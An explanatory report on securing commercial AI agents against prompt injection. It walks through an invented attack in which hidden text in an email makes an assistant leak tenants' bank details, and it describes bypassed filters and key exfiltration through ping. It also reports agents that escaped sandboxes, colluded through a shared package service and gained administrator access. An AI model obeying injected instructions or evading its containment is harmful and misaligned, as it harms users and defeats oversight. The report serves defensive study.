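# Security engineering in commercial AI agents and how it could be required

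## What is an AI agent product, and why is it hard to secure?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps, toward a goal set by a user. A language model by itself only predicts how a given text continues. A developer turns it into an agent by adding code that finds commands in the model's output, runs them, and returns the results to the model. Suppose a user wants a flight to Lisbon for under 200 euros. The model outputs a request to open an airline's website, the code opens it and returns the page's text to the model, and the process repeats until the flight is booked or the attempt fails.

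Companies sell agents for email, web browsing, programming, shopping and office paperwork. An agent product is the agent as customers receive it: the model, the surrounding code, the tools, the default settings and the hosting. The settings and hosting are easy to overlook, but the same model with the same tools poses a small risk on a rented server with an empty disk and a large one on a laptop that holds its owner's passwords. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five agencies from four allied countries, also counts memory and outside data sources as parts, and warns that every part gives attackers another way in.

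Whether a program counts as an agent depends on how independently it acts, which is a matter of degree. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a catalogue of 30 products, used four criteria to decide what to include. A product had to make consequential decisions with little oversight, pursue a broad goal (in practice, make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions), change things in the world (which meant having write access to a computer), and cope with vague or unfamiliar tasks. Twelve of the products were chat applications with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. Five worked mainly through a browser or a whole device, including Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, and thirteen were platforms that businesses use to automate office work. Write access is the most important criterion for security because it lets an agent do harm directly,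 rather than through a person acting on a bad answer, as with a chatbot.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Before each step, the product's code assembles a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) for the model. The sequence starts with the developer's standing instructions, followed by the user's request and then the results of earlier steps, such as web pages, emails, files and error messages. Much of this is untrusted content, meaning any text, file, image or tool output that someone other than the user or developer could have written. The model processes the whole sequence together and predicts what follows.

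Older software had a similar problem, called SQL injection, which developers have largely solved. In the 1990s attackers found that they could type commands in SQL, the language databases use, into an ordinary field on a web page, and a carelessly built site would run them. The fix was the parameterised query, which keeps the command separate from what the visitor typed, so the database never runs the visitor's text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that language models may never get such a fix, because a model only predicts the next token and has no internal separation between data and instructions. Developers can train a model to treat the two differently, or mark which text is which, but these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology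 lacks.

Developers tag each part of the stream as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and they train the model to use tool output as information without obeying instructions in it. The tags have only a weak effect. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate whose words the model is representing at each point. They trained the classifiers on identical web text inside different tags, so only the tags differed. They then ran a short conversation about gardening through gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with the right tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with tags that marked them as the user's words. Style outweighed the tags, and the team found the same pattern in other models. Across 1,000 attempts to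 make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where they measured the most.

Prompt injection is an attack that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions to the model, as when a customer tells a shop's support agent to disregard its refund limit. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides them in content the agent will read, and doesn't have to use the product. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains invisible text telling the recruiter's screening software to approve it. Simon Willison, who named the attack after SQL injection, complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that developers often confuse it with jailbreaking, where a user tricks a model into saying something embarrassing. He says they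 therefore dismiss prompt injection as the model maker's problem.

A developer can't have the model ignore every instruction that turns up in content, because following such instructions is often the agent's job. If a user tells an agent to deal with her mail and a colleague emails to ask for the signed lease, she wants the agent to send it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, argues that much of the difficulty arises because users give agents vague tasks, the agents have to pick up further instructions along the way, and prompt injection exploits that flexibility.

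### How an email assistant leaks a document

In this invented example, Dana works for a small property firm. She has connected an email assistant to her mailbox and the firm's shared drive, and has allowed it to send messages. On Monday morning she asks it to go through the weekend's mail and deal with anything routine.

1. The product's code puts the developer's instructions, Dana's request and a list of tools into the stream. The model outputs a call to the mailbox tool, and the code fetches eleven new messages.
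2. One message comes from a stranger. On Dana's screen it would be a dull question about parking. Below the question sits a paragraph in white letters on a white background, addressed to the assistant, which claims that Dana wants the tenants' bank details sent to an outside auditor. The code takes no notice of colour and passes on all the text.
3. The paragraph now stands in the same stream as Dana's own request, and it reads much like one. The model outputs a call to search the shared drive. The code runs the search with Dana's permissions, and the document joins the stream.
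4. The model outputs a call to email the document to the address in the hidden paragraph. The code sends it from Dana's account.
5. Dana gets her summary. It mentions the parking.

The mail server handled an ordinary message from an ordinary account, and nobody stole a password. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, in which someone without authority gets a more privileged program to use its authority for them.

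The attack is realistic, though it would not work every time, because the same model can respond differently to the same text. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported to the company in 2025. Written as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring, the email told the assistant that it had full authorisation and asked it to submit an employee's name and address to an outside system. In tests against ChatGPT, it worked half the time. The wording could pass for office correspondence, and OpenAI's engineers report that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble cons used on people. In the *LLMail-Inject* (2025) contest, participants attacked a simulated email assistant in the same way, by sending it emails. In *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), however, OpenAI reported that it had not yet seen attackers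 use the technique on a significant scale.

The theft was possible because Dana's assistant had access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Willison described this combination in June 2025 and called it the lethal trifecta. Removing any one of the three would have prevented the theft. Without access to the drive, the assistant could not have read the bank details. If it had read only Dana's own notes, it would not have read the stranger's paragraph, and if it could write only to Dana, it could not have sent the file to anyone else.

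Removing one of the three is hard because a mailbox alone provides them all: private emails, messages from strangers, and a way to send data out. A program can also leak data without sending an email. When it loads an image from a web address, that address can carry stolen text to whoever runs the server.

Willison's account covers data theft, which is not the only harm. OpenAI's engineers use a broader scheme from older security practice, in which an attacker needs a "source" (a way to influence the system) and a "sink" (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). This scheme also covers attacks that leak no secrets, such as tricking an agent into paying a false invoice. In one of OpenAI's examples, hidden text in an apartment listing gets an agent to recommend that apartment over better ones, an attack that works even if the agent has no private data.

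### Engineering around the model

Security engineering means designing, building, testing and maintaining a system so that it withstands attacks. The government-issued *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* spread this work across a system's design, development, deployment, operation and maintenance.

Security engineering for Dana's assistant would begin with threat modelling, which means listing who might attack, by what route and for what gain. "A stranger sends an email" would be near the top of the list. The developer then has to design against those threats, and could write code that refuses to send attachments to addresses Dana has never used, or that withdraws access to the drive once a stranger's text has entered the model's input. David C recommends a rule of the second sort, that a model processing someone's content should have no more privileges than that person would. Testing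 means having skilled people attack the product before release and after changes. Safe defaults mean that Dana gets the cautious configuration without opening a settings page. After release, the developer patches the routes that the designers missed and monitors for attacks. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so a run of failed tool calls can expose one early.

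Training a model to behave well lowers the chance that it will output the call to email the document, while security engineering determines what happens if it does. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes the strict view that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and enforce the rules in code outside the model. On this view, good training leaves the other defences with less to stop, but developers should never rely on it alone.

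Training has improved a great deal. The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios in which Anthropic tested its Opus 5 model. On a more general test from the security firm Gray Swan, the attackers' success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic also commissioned an outside evaluation of its coding agent, Claude Code, in "auto mode", where software instead of the user decides whether an action may proceed. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent models, according to Willison (2026), who wanted more independent confirmation. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that within three weeks of that comment, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that, by his count, works 80% of the time.

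These results are consistent. A fixed set of scenarios measures resistance to the attacks in the set, while Rehberger could devise a new one. A low success rate also offers less protection than it seems to when an attacker can send the same email to a hundred thousand inboxes for almost nothing. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI statement that called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams. In Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan are pessimistic about current models but concede that nobody knows whether a model that takes commands and untrusted input through one channel could be made immune.

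In practice, developers both train the model to resist attacks and add separate checks. OpenAI says training stops most of the attempts it knows of to steal information from ChatGPT conversations. For the rest, it uses a check that looks for information from the conversation in outgoing requests. If the check finds any, it either blocks the request or shows the user what would be sent.

A phone app does one fixed job, so its developer can list in advance the permissions it needs. Dana gives her assistant a new job every morning, in loosely worded English, and each job can need different permissions. Emailing bank details to an outside auditor is theft on Monday but could be exactly what she wants on Thursday. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists translating such requests into rules that code can enforce as an open research question.

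### Who can change what

The developer is the company that makes the agent, the deployer is the organisation that puts it into use, and the user is the person it acts for. They differ considerably in the control they have over the product's security.

The developer decides how the code assembles the stream, which tools exist, what the code checks before it runs a call, and what the product's default settings are. If the product is hosted, the developer can also fix a flaw for every customer at once. But it often cannot retrain the model. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 products they examined relied on just three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so a developer other than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google usually builds on a model that another company controls.

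Dana's firm is the deployer. It chooses whether to buy the assistant, which mailboxes and drives to connect, which features staff may switch on, and who reads the logs, but it cannot rewrite the product. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies direct their design advice mainly at developers, and their deployment advice at vendors and operators. They also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad access. Giving an assistant free access to a company's mail and files is hard to reconcile with that advice.

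Dana can do the least to secure the agent. She can phrase her request narrowly, withhold access to the drive, and carefully read each approval prompt (a request that she confirm an action before the agent takes it). OpenAI recommends all three to its users. She cannot see the hidden paragraph, inspect the stream, or change what the code checks.

Someone who buys an agent for private use is both deployer and user, and has more ways to make it less secure. Willison observes that when researchers report a leak, the vendor usually closes the route by which the data got out. But many products now let users add tools from different makers, often through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. A user who adds one tool that reads private files and another that fetches web pages may have recreated the three conditions, and Willison warns that vendors can do nothing at that point.

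## Which security controls exist for agents, and how well do they work?

Some security controls are ordinary code around the model, and others work on the model itself or on its input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as an untrusted component and relies on the surrounding code for security. It recommends a reference monitor, a small piece of trusted software that checks every action the model requests against a written policy and allows or refuses it. The monitor works the same way whether an attacker has manipulated the model or the model has made a mistake. For example, if the model generates a request to email the tenants' bank details to a stranger, the monitor can refuse it and prevent a breach.

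The paper gives two reasons for distrusting the model. A request in English can have several readings, so a model that works out what the user has authorised will sometimes get it wrong. Its behaviour can also differ from one run to the next, or change when an attacker rewords a sentence. When a developer removes an action from a written list of permitted actions, everything the list already excluded stays excluded, whereas a retrained model may resist one attack better and another worse. The paper acknowledges that outside controls take engineering effort, slow the agent down and make it somewhat less useful.

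### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses code can reach. Software outside the model enforces the limits, so nothing the model outputs should be able to lift them. Sandboxes matter most for agents that run code. If a hidden instruction causes a sandboxed programming agent to run malware, the malware can reach a copy of the project but not the owner's passwords.

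A sandbox would not have protected Dana, whose email assistant sent her tenants' bank details to a stranger. The assistant ran no programs and used the mailbox and the shared drive through tools that the developer had given it for that purpose. The drawback of a sandbox is that the agent can't use anything outside it, and someone has to decide what to put in.

Outbound network limits let the agent's code contact only the addresses on an approved list. They would block attacks that leak stolen text by putting it in the web address of an image. They would not have stopped the email with the bank details, because it left through the firm's own mail server, which any workable list would include. To block that email, the developer would also have to restrict recipients. An agent that browses the web loses most of its usefulness if the list is short.

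Both controls fail when they leave a gap. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asked for the user's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but it ran the ping command without asking. Ping tests whether another computer responds, and it starts by looking up that computer's name. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how a hidden prompt could make the agent put a stolen key into the name, so that the lookup would send the key to the attacker.

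OpenAI had a more serious failure during internal training and testing, with some of its models' safeguards switched off. No outside attacker directed its agents, which ran in separate sandboxes but shared a service that supplied software packages. The agents used this service to communicate with one another and get around the network limits. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

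*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that OpenAI's barriers failed because the package service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf and its storage connected runs that should have been separate. The paper presents these identifiable faults as a reply to some critics, who conclude that a capable enough model will find the flaws in anything that confines it. But someone has to find such faults before the agent does, and the paper acknowledges that this is difficult when containment depends on large, general-purpose services. Anthropic reported a milder case in September 2026, which it rated as low severity, in which an outside tester saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment.

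### Permissions that fit the task

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its current task needs, usually through scoped credentials. Instead of Dana's full login, the assistant gets a key that expires after an hour and either opens one folder or permits reading but not sending. On Monday, Dana asked only for help with her mail. If the assistant had held a key only to her mailbox, it could not have searched the drive, and the bank details would have stayed there. It could still have forwarded private messages.

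The hard part is choosing the permissions. If a colleague emails a user to ask for the signed lease, an assistant without access to the drive can't send it, so the user has to send it herself or approve more access. A developer could have a second model read each request and set the permissions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this unsatisfactory, because the rest of the system would then rely on a model as unpredictable as the agent, and an attacker could try to manipulate that model too.

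### Rules that check each call

A developer can also write code that inspects every tool call just before it runs. The rule against sending attachments to addresses Dana has never emailed would have stopped the theft, however persuasive the hidden paragraph was. It would not stop the agent from pasting bank details into the body of a message, or from sending attachments to an attacker Dana had already emailed. It would also block the first file she wanted to send to a new client.

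Developers often assume that rules enforced by ordinary code make an agent worse at its work. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption. The paper calls such checks symbolic guardrails, as opposed to neural guardrails, which use a second model to evaluate the agent's actions. The researchers first reviewed 80 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for agent security and safety, and found that 85% stated no requirement precise enough to verify.

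They then looked for rules that code could enforce. Two benchmarks, for an airline's customer service agent and an in-car voice assistant, came with written policies. For a third benchmark, for a medical records assistant, the team had language models draft a policy. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements that applied to the agents, or 74%. All but five of those 93 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.

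Finally, the team ran agents on the three benchmarks with and without the checks. Both versions had the full policy in their instructions.

| Agent and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without checks | Tasks completed, without checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline service, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
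| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks, violations of these rules fell to zero, which the design guarantees because the code rejects any call that breaks one. The agents also completed at least as many tasks as they did without the checks. The airline gains could be due to chance, as that benchmark has only 50 tasks. The in-car and medical gains in the table were statistically significant, although a medical agent with more general tools and no checks completed 64% of tasks, too close to the 67% completed with checks to tell apart. Based on the transcripts, Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal helps because the error message explains which rule the call broke, and the agent then tries a permitted alternative. In another 50 medical tasks, simulated users tried to talk the agent into breaking a rule, and without checks it did so 62% of the time.

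These results are good evidence that the trade-off isn't necessary, but only for agents with a fixed job and a short list of tools. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents set out checkable rules for the agent as a whole, and such rules are hard to write when the user can ask for anything. Even in a narrow job, some rules are hard to code. The airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and code can't easily tell what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce that, but it would ignore customers who phrase the request differently.

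### Tracking where data came from

Permissions control whether an agent can access a document, but they don't limit what it does with the contents. Information flow control adds that limit, using code that labels each piece of data with its origin and sensitivity and keeps the labels attached as the data moves. In Dana's assistant, the bank details would be labeled "confidential" and the stranger's email "untrusted". A rule could then block any message to an outside address that combines the two. The assistant could still read the drive and answer strangers.

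*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven real attacks on agents and classifies every one as a failure of information flow, which suggests that information-flow control would be the most valuable control. But the paper analyzes the attacks after the event, and nobody has yet made this control work well with language models. A model mixes everything it reads, so the code outside it can't determine which input shaped which part of the output. To be safe, the code has to assume that each output carries the labels of everything the model has read. After a morning's mail, everything Dana's assistant wrote would count as both confidential and untrusted, and the rule would block all its messages to outsiders.

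A research design called CaMeL avoids part of this difficulty by separating the choice of steps from the data. A model turns the user's request into a short program. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs the program and checks its steps against a policy. The stranger's paragraph could supply text for Dana's summary, but it couldn't add a search of the drive to the program.

This suits requests that spell out what to do. Dana's request to deal with anything routine is harder because the right steps depend on what the messages ask for. An attacker could also corrupt a value that a legitimate step uses, such as the account number on an invoice. Developers can add exceptions, such as letting certain confidential data out or trusting a known sender for one purpose. Each exception makes the assistant more useful, but someone has to authorise it safely.

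### Training, filters and logs

A model trained to resist injection would probably have ignored the white paragraph and reported the question about parking. Training can also help against attacks that no rule covers, and it has little downside for Dana unless the model also starts ignoring her colleague's request for the lease. But a developer can't predict which wording will get through.

Filters scan incoming text, usually with a smaller model, and flag or remove whatever looks like an attack. A filter might have caught the paragraph in Dana's mail, since it addressed the assistant directly, but it might have missed a reworded version. Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, tested a public filter on requests for a forbidden file. The filter caught a demand to read the file and send its contents to an outside address, but let through a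 request that described the file as random text that was safe to read. The agent then opened the file in four of five trials.

That was a small student experiment with old models, and the attacker typed the requests directly. But better filters can also be bypassed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which attackers combined one attack optimised against the model with another optimised against its filter, and got past both. Filters also take time to run, and a false alarm can delay ordinary mail.

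Logs record each request, tool call and result. A log would not have prevented the theft, but Dana's firm could have used it to find out which document was stolen and to warn the tenants. The firm would first have needed a reason to look, because the summary Dana received mentioned only the parking. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, observe that most agent products show a history of tool calls, but that the history is so long and complex that a person would find it very hard to inspect. Automatic monitoring can narrow the search, but someone still has to pay for the storage and follow up the alerts, and the log becomes another collection of private data to protect.

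### How often attacks succeed

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) described an early set of tests in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025. The tested agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and worked in simulated settings, such as an office and a bank. In the office, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and British colleagues then developed new attacks for that model on some of the office tasks and tried them on the others, and the success rate rose to 81%. The model is long out of date, but the increase shows how much a fixed set of attacks can miss.

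Competitions test agents against attacks that people invent as they go. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 million attacks on agents running 22 models, of which more than 60,000 succeeded. In a later competition, analysed by Dziemian and colleagues, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running 13 models. The security firm Gray Swan held it with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several AI developers. The 41 scenarios covered office tools, programming and operating a computer through its screen. In most of them, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it.

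CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that contestants hijacked every model at least once, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not consistently harder to hijack. An attack had to stay secret to count as a success, so agents took harmful actions more often than these rates suggest. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did so in 1% to 3%.

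Contestants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew which action to trigger. Real attackers rarely know that much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the rates also include failed drafts and beginners' attempts, and a finished attack succeeds far more often. When the team reran attacks that had beaten Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. The 44 attacks in their collection that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. One template, which told the agent it was in a simulation, worked in 21 of the scenarios with only small changes.

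Models have improved since then. The figures come mainly from system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety that developers publish with new models. Digital Applied (2026), summarising the card for Claude Fable 5, reports that attacks that adapt to the model succeeded 0.41% of the time in programming tasks, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the related Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every reported injection test. It also reported that the new model was more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

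How well an agent resists attack depends largely on the kind of work it does. VentureBeat reported, citing the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, that all 200 attack attempts failed in a restricted programming environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. A good score in programming therefore tells a company little about how safely an agent will handle web pages.

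### Repeated and automated attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 0.5%, the lowest rate in the competition, that chance is about 39% in 100 attempts and about 92% in 500. At 8.5%, eight attempts are enough for an even chance.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula exaggerates what an attacker gains by repetition alone. At 17.8% per attempt, it predicts virtually certain success long before the 200th try, but the measured rate for Opus 4.6 after 200 tries was 78.6%, or 57.1% with the extra safeguards. CAISI found the same pattern when it repeated five attacks 25 times each. Average success rose from 57% to 80%, while the formula predicts nearly 100%. Some attacks probably fail almost every time on a given task, so repeating them helps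 little. The formula can also understate the danger from an attacker who learns from each failure, since a wording that has worked once often works again.

Whether assistants fail independently hardly matters to an attacker who sends the same email to 100,000 mailboxes. If the email fools one assistant in 200, it leads to 500 thefts on average either way.

Automation has made skilled attacks cheap, so attackers can afford more attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's models tried to break into a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest cost about $50.

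AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and the test network contained a configuration error. The model was attacking a network, so these are not prices for prompt injection. But it formed a hypothesis, tested it and adjusted, as an attacker does when refining an injection. Other models cost much less to run. The Decoder reported that in an earlier set of AISI's network tests, a run of fixed length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download.

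### Established engineering and the open problem

Developers of operating systems, browsers and business software have used sandboxes, network limits, scoped credentials, checks on each call and logs for years, and developers can build them into agents now. Attack-resistant models and filters make successful attacks rarer, but nobody can guarantee that they will stop a particular attack. Information flow control has a long history in ordinary software but is still a research problem when a language model handles the data.

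No one has fully solved the problem of how an agent should decide which instructions to follow in the material it reads. A developer can largely avoid the problem by narrowing the product. An airline agent that only looks up and changes bookings doesn't need to follow instructions in a stranger's email, and Hong and colleagues found no sign that strict rules made such an agent less useful. The developer of an assistant that acts on whatever arrives in a mailbox can't avoid the problem. They can limit what a successful prompt injection can reach, but they must then either accept that some injections will succeed or remove some of the functions the user wanted.

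## How well are commercial agents secured in practice?

Developers could build most of those established controls into an agent today. It is hard to check whether they have, because many commercial agents run on the developer's servers, where outsiders can't inspect the code. Outsiders can read what the company publishes or, with permission, try to break in, and researchers have done far more of the former.

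### What companies disclose

The AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues first published in February 2026, describes 30 products as they stood on 31 December 2025. The researchers used language models to find 95 candidates, then screened them by hand. A product had to act with some independence, be prominent, and let an ordinary customer use it for general tasks without writing software. Prominence could mean that people often searched for the product or that its developer was worth at least a billion dollars. These rules excluded, for instance, agents that only review contracts and agents that a company keeps for its own staff.

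Seven researchers then filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, 1,350 in all, and a colleague checked every entry. They relied on public documents, demonstrations and correspondence, and did not attack any of the products. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% of the companies replied, with substantive comments on just four of the agents.

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, including sandboxing, outside testing and known incidents. Across the 30 agents, the team found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in these fields. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and the team found no information on third-party testing for 23 agents. Nine agents had a documented sandbox, while another nine had no documented guardrails of any kind.

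Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 agents reached the highest levels of autonomy, and only these four among them had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself. For other products, a buyer may find a card for the underlying model, but it does not cover the tools or permissions that the developer added. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer complained that many developers treat safety as a matter for the underlying model and publish hardly anything about the agent itself. The tests of Claude Opus 4.6 showed that the same model can be far easier to attack in one kind of work than in another.

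All four cards come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train their own models. Companies that sell platforms for office work tend instead to offer assurance through compliance with general standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which cover how an organisation manages information security. The team found at least one such standard for 25 of the 30 agents. But compliance is little evidence of how an agent behaves when it reads a hostile email. HubSpot, whose Breeze product lets businesses build agents around their customer records, reported that an outside firm had carried out a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission. It published neither the method nor the results. For seven of the 13 office platforms, the companies described guardrails that customers could set up themselves, but no sandbox.

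Security also varied among browser agents. ChatGPT Agent ran on a hosted virtual computer, with limited network access from its command line, and asked the user before paying for anything. Perplexity's Comet did not ask for such confirmation once the user had given it a task. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation, outside testing or sandbox for Comet, although Perplexity had published research on resisting prompt injection.

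Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" where they had found nothing public and "None" where they had confirmed absence, so a "None found" entry doesn't prove that a company neglects security. The company might sandbox its agent without mentioning it, or test every release and keep the results from attackers and competitors. Similarly, an entry that records a sandbox shows only that the developer has described one, because the team did not test whether it works.

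The first version of the Index, like the university's announcement, counted five agents with published security incidents or concerns: Google Gemini Enterprise, Microsoft Copilot Studio, ChatGPT, Opera Neon and Comet. The revised version counts eight with known incidents or concerns. Both counts can include agents in which a researcher demonstrated and reported a weakness, so they don't measure how many agents criminals have compromised. They may also be skewed toward famous products, which researchers have more reason to examine.

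### IBM's penetration tests

Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, describe two unnamed commercial products that their team at IBM Research attacked in 2025. Both had gone through stricter development and review than most open-source agents, so they might have been expected to have fewer or subtler flaws.

One product was an assistant for programmers who use GitHub, a website where developers store and discuss code. People can report a fault in a project there by posting an "issue". When the project's owner put a special tag on an issue, the assistant copied the project's code, looked for the cause and posted a suggested fix. It could also write the new code and submit it for the owner's approval.

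The testers played a stranger who could post issues but couldn't change the project. They hid instructions to the assistant in a GitHub issue, using a link with no visible label. The owner saw an ordinary bug report with some blank space, while the assistant received the raw text, including the instructions. Even an owner who read the whole issue carefully before tagging it would have set off the attack. If an attempt failed, the assistant's detailed replies showed what had gone wrong, so an attacker could practice on their own project before trying a valuable one.

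With this method, the testers could corrupt the assistant's advice. When an issue contradicted the code, the assistant often treated the issue as correct, and a forged error report could lead it to change its working copy and recommend a bad fix.

The testers could also take over the computer that ran the assistant. The developers had let the assistant run only approved command-line commands, chosen from those it used often in benchmark tests. Some of these commands have little-known features that start other programs. The filter compared text with fixed patterns and missed those features, so the testers could run their own code. They then connected to an outside server and found that the assistant's environment could access cloud storage holding copies of other projects that used the service.

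The other product let customers assemble chatbot agents from ready-made tools and publish them. Two of the tools ran customers' programs on the provider's servers. When the testers asked for code that would open a connection to the outside, the model output a warning that the code might be unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The tool for building new tools was even easier to abuse because it ran whatever the customer typed without involving the model.

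Once inside, the testers found no limits on outgoing connections and few on the requests a program could make to the operating system. They could also read security certificates and the addresses of internal services. Files remained from one session to the next, so one customer might have come across another's.

Neither product had a properly closed sandbox or limits on outbound network traffic, and both ran programs with more access than those programs needed. A developer can fix these flaws without solving prompt injection. The agent builder would have needed the same fixes even without a language model, because its customers could run code directly on the servers.

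Eykholt and colleagues later asked the development teams what they had relied on. The GitHub assistant's team said that users who tag an issue are "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But the instructions were in hidden text, and users can't agree to instructions they can't see. The argument would be weak even if all the text were visible, because an owner who asks for a bug to be fixed has not agreed to let a stranger into the provider's cloud storage, and the owners of the other projects in that storage had not tagged the issue.

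The team had also trusted the command filter and the company's existing cloud infrastructure, which had hosted ordinary applications. The monitoring there did not flag the attack because the assistant's actions came from a trusted internal service rather than an unknown outside address. The agent builder had few restrictions because its developers thought of it as a playground and assumed that customers would add safeguards before putting an agent to real use.

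Two products are too few to estimate how common such flaws are, and a team whose penetration tests found nothing would have had less reason to publish. The testers also had the GitHub assistant's source code, although they judge that a determined attacker could have succeeded without it. Still, the tests are the closest look at commercial agents from the inside, and they found basic flaws that internal review had missed. Eykholt and colleagues think securing an agent now takes more expertise than the typical developer has. They want researchers to supply ready-made sandboxes that developers can add with a simple call, instead of continuing to urge them to develop securely.

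### Four open-source agents compared

Open-source agents are easier to compare because researchers can install them and watch what they do. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines four personal assistants that run on the user's own machine. OpenClaw is by far the most popular. IronClaw is a security-focused rewrite, Nanobot has a deliberately small codebase, and NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a restricted environment. These open-source projects are poor stand-ins for a hosted commercial service, but Eykholt and colleagues note that commercial agents often copy or build on projects like them.

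An operating system stops one user from reading another's private files, whatever that user types. Pirch and colleagues tested whether the four agents restrict the language model in the same way by trying 16 attacks on each. Some attacks came through an add-on that the agent had installed, and others came from a person who was allowed to send it messages. The researchers mostly kept the default settings and restored a clean machine before each test. They monitored the operating system directly instead of relying on the agent's reports of what had happened. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

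| Agent | Attacks that worked | Attacks that failed | Not applicable | Successes among the 5 attacks aimed at sandboxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| IronClaw | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Nanobot | 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | 11 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

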